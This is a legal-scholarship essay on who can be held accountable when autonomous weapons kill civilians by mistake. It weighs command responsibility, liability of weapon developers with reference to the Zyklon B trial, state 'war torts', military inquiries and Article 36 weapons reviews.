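Scharf and Bazzy want judges to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders would then have duties for these systems similar to those they have for their troops. The duty to train would become a duty to design and test the system properly. The duty to intervene would require monitoring the system and having a means of stopping it. Since nobody can usefully discipline software, punishment would fall on the people behind it. They would also count operators, procurement officers and developers as a kind of commander, because each has some authority over what the system does.

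The main change would be to the mental element, since a prosecutor would have to prove only that the commander should have known what the system was doing or about to do, not that the commander was virtually certain of the result. This would make it easier to convict a commander who kept launching the munition after it had hit several farm trucks. It might not cover a single launch with a 2% chance of a wrongful strike, because so small a chance gives little warning that one is about to happen. It would not cover a commander whom thorough tests had misled. Scharf and Bazzy themselves acknowledge that opaque systems make it difficult to prove what a commander should have known, and Zamani adds that commanders often lack the expertise to predict how these systems will behave.

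The proposal also treats the system as a subordinate without establishing that the subordinate committed a crime. Scharf and Bazzy say that the systems they discuss are not sentient and do not decide autonomously, which makes it harder to say that the systems commit crimes. Article 22(2) of the Statute requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and not to extend it by analogy. A defendant would argue that such a large change should be left to states, which can amend the Statute.

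Scharf and Bazzy's examples also differ from autonomous weapons. Lavender and Gospel are Israeli systems that recommended targets in Gaza for people to approve. Analysts reportedly often spent only twenty seconds on each of Lavender's targets, but a court could still examine their decision to approve a particular target. An autonomous weapon can attack a target without anyone having made such a decision.

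Scharf and Bazzy also propose prosecuting people who knowingly contribute to dangerous systems as accessories of a "digital co-perpetrator". They rely on *Katanga*, in which the Court convicted Katanga as an accessory for supplying arms and support. But Katanga helped a group of people who shared a criminal purpose, and Article 25(3)(d), under which the Court convicted him, requires such a group. A targeting program has no purpose of its own, so the judgment is weak authority for treating it as a co-perpetrator.

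McDougall is sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that command responsibility cannot fill the gap where the commander did nothing really wrong, and that where there was real wrongdoing, prosecutors can probably charge the commander as a perpetrator anyway. The last point is doubtful, because a negligent commander lacks the intent that Article 30 requires of a perpetrator. A workable version of "digital subordinates" would therefore reach some people whom the present law does not.

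### Are unpunished mistakes a gap?

Crootof regards such cases as inevitable. She imagines a marine weapon that patrols an area for enemy warships and torpedoes a cruise ship, and a land-based weapon that enters a remote village and kills everyone there. She argues that because autonomous weapons are complex and unpredictable, some will eventually do things that look like war crimes even though nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, and then no one will be criminally liable. *Katanga* appears to exclude liability for recklessness as well, so the gap at the International Criminal Court may be wider than she describes.

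This contradicts McFarland's claim that precautions would bridge any accountability gap, if he means criminal accountability. But it is compatible with his claim that the law would keep its normative power, because Crootof would have states answer for harm that criminal law cannot reach. Bo similarly argues that accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes when nobody had the necessary intent or knowledge. McFarland can accept that as a description of Article 30 and still maintain that people made the decisions behind the weapon.

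Kevin Jon Heller, in a 2023 article to which Bo replies, denies that this is a special problem. Normally reliable missiles sometimes malfunction and kill civilians, and soldiers sometimes attack vehicles they honestly mistake for enemy tanks, but neither is a war crime. Heller says the gap would matter only if it were larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers, and he expects autonomous weapons to misidentify fewer targets. His argument supports McFarland's claim about the law's normative power.

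Bo agrees that the gap already exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's account of how responsibility can disappear within an ordinary strike. The analyst blames the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander blames the intelligence, and everyone can believe that someone else was at fault. AI adds more people to this chain, including programmers and those who label its training data. Bo also rejects the comparison between human and machine error, because armed forces mostly use humans and machines together. She expects the law to move towards punishing people for failures of supervision and for taking foreseeable risks. That would change the law McFarland describes, so her prediction does not contradict his account.

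Whether the gap would be "larger" also depends on whether we measure the number or the share of wrongful deaths for which nobody can be convicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians, 30 of them deliberately, and that autonomous weapons in the same war would kill 40, all by accident. The number falls from 70 to 40, but the share rises from 70% to 100%. Heller's argument fits the number, and the campaigners' fears fit the share. The number seems more important for protecting civilians, though that will not satisfy someone who thinks a person should be held responsible for every victim's death.

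Unlike McFarland, McDougall thinks a gap can exist, but denies that it is a good reason for a ban. States have usually prohibited conduct before making it an international crime. McDougall represented Australia in negotiations over new weapons crimes in the Rome Statute, and recalls that most delegations wanted to see an existing prohibition first. Banning whatever criminal law cannot punish would reverse that order. The argument for a ban would also require banning human soldiers, whose honest mistakes go unpunished too. Human Rights Watch could reply that when a soldier kills, a court at least has a direct perpetrator to question. But this matters most when the soldier killed deliberately, and a weapon has no malice of its own.

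McDougall says that states can amend the law if they want somebody to be criminally liable for these deaths, although agreement may be "exceedingly difficult". They would then have to choose a defendant who deserves punishment. Neha Jain proposes the commander who reviews what the weapon can do and authorises its use in an operation. That commander would be liable for failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, if the failure was a gross departure from reasonable care. In the example, the officer who could have kept the munition away from that road would be responsible for the 2% report, instead of the operator who had orders to launch it. McDougall accepts that this officer is a better defendant than the operator, but points out that nobody could be convicted if the officer had taken proper care.

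## Weapon developers, and accountability outside criminal trials

If autonomy moves decisions from soldiers to the people who build weapons, McFarland's answer depends on whether the law can hold those people accountable. *Mind the Gap*, his 2014 article with Tim McCormack in *International Law Studies*, examines whether developers can be guilty of war crimes. A developer here is anyone who helps define a weapon's behaviour before its use, such as a programmer, an engineer or their manager. The article predates the Human Rights Watch report of the same name.

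McFarland and McCormack outlined the most likely grounds for convicting developers, but warned that existing statutes and case law may pose significant obstacles. On this point, McFarland is closer to Human Rights Watch's position than his general answer suggests.

### Why developers are hard to convict

A war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but most weapons development happens in peacetime. McFarland and McCormack, as reported by Peretko in *The Act of Killing*, point out that work done in peacetime or in the lead-up to a war falls outside the required period. On the blog Rethinking SLIC, Jindan-Karena Mann reaches the same conclusion about programmers. On this view, an engineer who set a drone's matching threshold at 95% two years before the war would not have committed a war crime by doing so, however careless the choice. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante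 Bellum*, sees this as a general failing and wants international law to cover the "silent decisions" that contractors and military headquarters make long before the fighting.

This obstacle is smaller for software than for a shell, because developers can keep changing software after delivery. A programmer who releases a new targeting model during a war, for use in that war, is plainly acting in connection with it.

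Even during a war, the developer usually acts before there is any crime to take part in. This does not rule out prosecution. In *Blaškić*, a case McFarland discusses in the chapter, the Yugoslav tribunal held that an accomplice can give help before the crime and far from where it happens. But somebody must go on to commit or attempt the crime. An operator who launches a munition at supply trucks in good faith and hits a farm truck commits no crime, so the developer cannot be an accomplice.

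Developers also seldom know of a particular crime. They know that their weapon will kill people, and perhaps how often it errs, but not who will use it against whom. Mann describes a weapon that keeps learning as it roams, misreads a key indicator and attacks a group of civilians, which neither the programmer nor the commander intended. Accomplices don't need exact knowledge under the Yugoslav tribunal's *Furundžija* judgment, which McFarland also cites. It is enough for them to be aware that someone will probably commit one of a number of crimes. A developer who knows only that a weapon has a 2% error rate still lacks this awareness, because an honest error is not a crime.

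Whatever knowledge exists may be spread among many people. Crootof cites a description of programs with millions of lines of code, written by teams in which nobody knows the whole program. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, adds that vast training datasets can influence a system in ways that no individual controls or knows about.

### Routes to a conviction

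A developer who deliberately makes a weapon kill civilians can be guilty as a direct perpetrator. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, imagines a rogue programmer in the armed forces who alters the code so that the weapon classifies civilians as combatants. In Coco's example, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals and refugee shelters. Coco compares this to pulling a trigger, provided that corrupting the data counts as an "attack". Such cases are probably rare because, as Winter points out, programmers have little motive for sabotage and their teammates would almost always notice it.

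The Rome Statute also covers a person who commits a crime through another person, including an innocent one. A programmer who hid the fault and let an unsuspecting soldier launch the weapon would fit this description. Some lawyers would treat the weapon itself as the innocent agent. Coco objects that an AI system is an instrument, not a person, so whoever uses it to commit a crime is a direct perpetrator. Coco admits that the distinction matters little, because the human is a perpetrator either way.

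The International Criminal Court normally requires intent for both routes. A developer who foresaw a serious risk of attacks on civilians and released the weapon anyway would be more likely to be convicted by a court that accepted recklessness, as the Yugoslav tribunal did.

Several people can also commit a crime jointly. Coco imagines a data analyst who conceals a targeting system's false positives, an engineer who overrides its safeguards, and a general who authorises the strike. The International Criminal Court would require a common plan that was virtually certain to result in a crime, and an essential contribution from each of them, and few weapons programmes meet these conditions.

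Winter argues that developers can and should be liable in certain contexts under the third form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslav tribunal developed from Second World War cases. Under this form, people who share a criminal purpose are also liable for crimes outside their plan if those crimes were foreseeable and they willingly took the risk. The doctrine would relax the mental element, but the group must still have a criminal purpose, and Winter accepts that programmers generally work lawfully. The Rome Statute also has no clear equivalent of this third form. The proposal would therefore be most useful before another tribunal, against developers who had knowingly joined a criminal campaign.

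### What the suppliers of Zyklon B knew

Aiding and abetting seems to suit developers better, because it covers people who provide the means for someone else's crime. Winter writes that McFarland and McCormack assumed it would apply to developers much as it had to the suppliers of Zyklon B, the poison gas used in Nazi extermination camps.

A British military court in Hamburg tried three men from the firm Tesch and Stabenow in March 1946. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Zyklon B Case* (1947) records that they were charged with supplying gas for the extermination of concentration camp prisoners "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The gas had an ordinary use in killing lice and other vermin. The lawyer for Bruno Tesch, the firm's owner, argued that supplying a material with legitimate purposes was not a war crime.

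Much of the evidence therefore concerned whether the accused knew how the gas was being used. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's account of a meeting with senior military officers. According to that account, the officers told Tesch of a plan to kill Jews with prussic acid, the main ingredient of Zyklon B. Tesch suggested releasing it in an enclosed space, as his firm did to kill vermin, and undertook to train SS men. A stenographer said Tesch had told her in about June 1942 that the gas was killing people. The prosecutor said deliveries had nonetheless grown, until Auschwitz was receiving nearly two tons a month in early 1944.

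In *The Zyklon B Case*, Tesch denied knowing anything about the killings. The court sentenced him to death, along with Karl Weinbacher, the deputy who ran the business while Tesch travelled. It acquitted Joachim Drosihn, the senior gassing technician, who argued that he had not known of the killings and had no control over the supply of gas.

A developer who keeps sending an army targeting updates after learning that it uses the weapon to massacre villagers is in much the same position as Tesch, unlike one whose weapon hits a farm truck by mistake. Drosihn's acquittal also suggests that an engineer with no say over deliveries may be less likely to be convicted than the manager who signs the contract, even if the engineer understands the weapon far better. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility depends on control over the weapon's behaviour.

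Winter thinks the comparison with Zyklon B fails. In *Tadić*, the Yugoslav tribunal described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" to assisting a specific crime, and developers hardly ever direct their work at one. Later case law is less favourable to Winter's argument. The Special Court for Sierra Leone rejected specific direction as a requirement in 2013, when it upheld the conviction of Charles Taylor, Liberia's former president, for aiding crimes by Sierra Leonean rebels. McFarland also discusses the Taylor case.

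The Rome Statute is strict in a different way, because it requires the accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A supplier who knew about the killings but cared only about the sale could deny having that purpose. Winter's conclusion therefore holds for most developers before the International Criminal Court, mainly because they neither know of a crime nor mean to help with one.

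### War torts

Criminal law can apply to a malicious developer and perhaps a knowing supplier, but it mostly doesn't apply to a careless developer. Coco considers lowering the standard to negligence, and reports that Christine Carpenter proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for "ultrahazardous" attacks that use AI. Crootof opposes extending criminal law to accidents in which nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

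Crootof's alternative comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which McFarland surveys on pages 166–167. In an ordinary tort case, a victim sues a company or government in a domestic court, usually for carelessness or a defective product. Human Rights Watch has set out the immunities that block such claims in the United States. Under Crootof's proposal, the state that used the weapon would instead be liable for "war torts", her term for serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility. She argues for strict liability, so a claimant would not have to prove that the officer or programmer was at fault, and the main remedy would be compensation.

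Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many strangers by accident and helped to create modern tort law. Legislators did not want to ban the machines, but somebody had to pay for the injuries. She thinks autonomous weapons are similarly too useful to prohibit and may prove more humane than soldiers. Holding states liable would give them a financial reason to test the weapons better, and states could pass some of that pressure on to developers through contracts.

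It is not obvious which court would hear claims under the proposal. The International Criminal Court can order reparations for victims, but only from a person it has convicted. American courts can hear some foreigners' claims for violations of international law, but the Supreme Court has largely excluded claims about events abroad. Crootof notes that states have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental harm but brought few of them into force. She concludes that states have little interest in effective international tort liability.

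Her definition may also leave out some of the accidents that prompted it. If an attack caused by a malfunction does not violate international humanitarian law, as the United States maintains, it is not a war tort, and strict liability does not apply. Crootof cites an older proposal by Michael Reisman that avoids this problem by having states compensate civilians for unintended injuries whether or not anyone violated the law of war.

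### Inquiries inside the armed forces

Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that scholars have overlooked the inquiries, disciplinary measures and reforms that armed forces and other government bodies already use after a suspected violation. These administrative law processes need no new court, and they make soldiers and officials answer to their own institution. Investigators can apply the institution's rules without proving criminal intent, and can recommend discipline for an individual or changes to the whole organisation.

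This flexibility suits accidents with many causes. In the same part of the chapter, McFarland mentions the Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An inquiry into an accident like that can examine how officials bought and tested the software, and it can lead to new identification settings and better crew training even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Discipline does not extend to a contractor's programmers in the same way, but the government can change the contract or switch to another contractor.

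Dickinson acknowledges that the process depends on officials who are willing to use it. That is a serious weakness when the institution under investigation also chose the weapon. Dickinson replies that bureaucracies are not monolithic, and that regular investigations create a group of experts inside government who take the law seriously and influence their colleagues. But these experts do not work for the victims. A bereaved family abroad may never learn that an officer was reprimanded, and the process does not guarantee them compensation. It is easier to accept Dickinson's more modest claim that administrative accountability will sometimes be all that is available in practice, and that governments should therefore make it as strong as they can.

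### Reviewing a weapon before its use

Tort claims and inquiries begin after somebody has been hurt. McFarland ends the chapter with weapons reviews, which he values as "prospective" accountability. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Buchan (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that apply in peacetime as well as in war.

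A review can therefore examine developers' choices at a stage when the law of war crimes hardly applies. A reviewer could ask why the engineers chose a threshold of 95% instead of 99%, and whether they had tested the software anywhere except a desert. The state is responsible for the review and judges the weapon against its own legal obligations. If the weapon fails the review, the state can reject it, have it redesigned or restrict where commanders may use it.

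McFarland and Assaad (2023), in *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, add that reviews assure commanders that their weapons are lawful and make developers more aware of the law. However, they find little evidence that states bound by Article 36 generally comply with it. Only a handful of states are known to conduct reviews, and one of them, the United States, is not a party to the Protocol.

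Autonomy makes the reviewer's task harder. A review does not normally cover the rules on targeting, because a human attacker applies them later. If the weapon selects the targets, the reviewer must assess whether and how reliably it can comply with those rules. Lawyers disagree about how certain even a human attacker must be that a target is lawful. The Yugoslav tribunal referred to a "reasonable belief", while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Some commentators want a machine to do at least as well as a trained human operator, and better where possible.

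Nobody can test complex software in every situation. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon can encounter 20 kinds of event and that a mission consists of 10 events in a row. That gives 20¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10 trillion. At a thousand simulated tests a second, running them all would take more than three centuries. Reviewers have to rely on samples and on some understanding of how the software reaches decisions, but McFarland and Assaad note that some of the most capable algorithms are too opaque for even their creators to explain a particular decision in detail.

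The difficulty grows if the weapon continues to learn after deployment, because its behaviour in the field may differ from what the reviewers approved. McFarland and Assaad think some of this learning is harmless. For example, a weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving target does the same task more efficiently, and needs no new review if the change adds no legal risk. But the weapon does need a new review if it learns to attack targets closer to civilians than the original review assumed, even if it then destroys more targets.

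Many commentators therefore propose repeated reviews after deployment. McFarland and Assaad see a legal problem with this, because Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, and between reviews the weapon may fight in a way that nobody has assessed. They say each review must therefore cover both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next one. Engineers would probably have to limit the weapon's learning to make this possible. Reviewers would also need access to the weapons during a war, and if each unit learned from its own experience, they might have to examine every one.

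Armed forces already struggle to keep up with changes that people make to weapons by hand. Under the US rules described in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, its legal opinion is no longer valid and a central office has to conduct a new review. The article cites the war in Ukraine as evidence that this centralised process cannot match the speed of innovation at the front.

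Reviews cannot replace accountability after an attack, because even a perfect system of reviews would give the victims of a later failure nobody to hold to account. Human Rights Watch wants punishment partly so that victims can see a guilty party condemned, and a legal opinion written years before the attack condemns nobody. Article 36 also does not require the state to publish the opinion.

A weapon review can still help to establish responsibility, because it records what the tests found, what limits the reviewers set and who approved the weapon. If the record showed that the weapon mistook people on crutches for riflemen, an officer who had read it and released the weapon without restrictions could not plausibly claim ignorance. A clean review, by contrast, is good evidence that the people involved took reasonable care. Better reviews should therefore reduce wrongful deaths, but they will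 also make it harder to blame anyone for those that still occur. The families of those victims would probably have to seek compensation from the state, which may have no legal duty to pay it.
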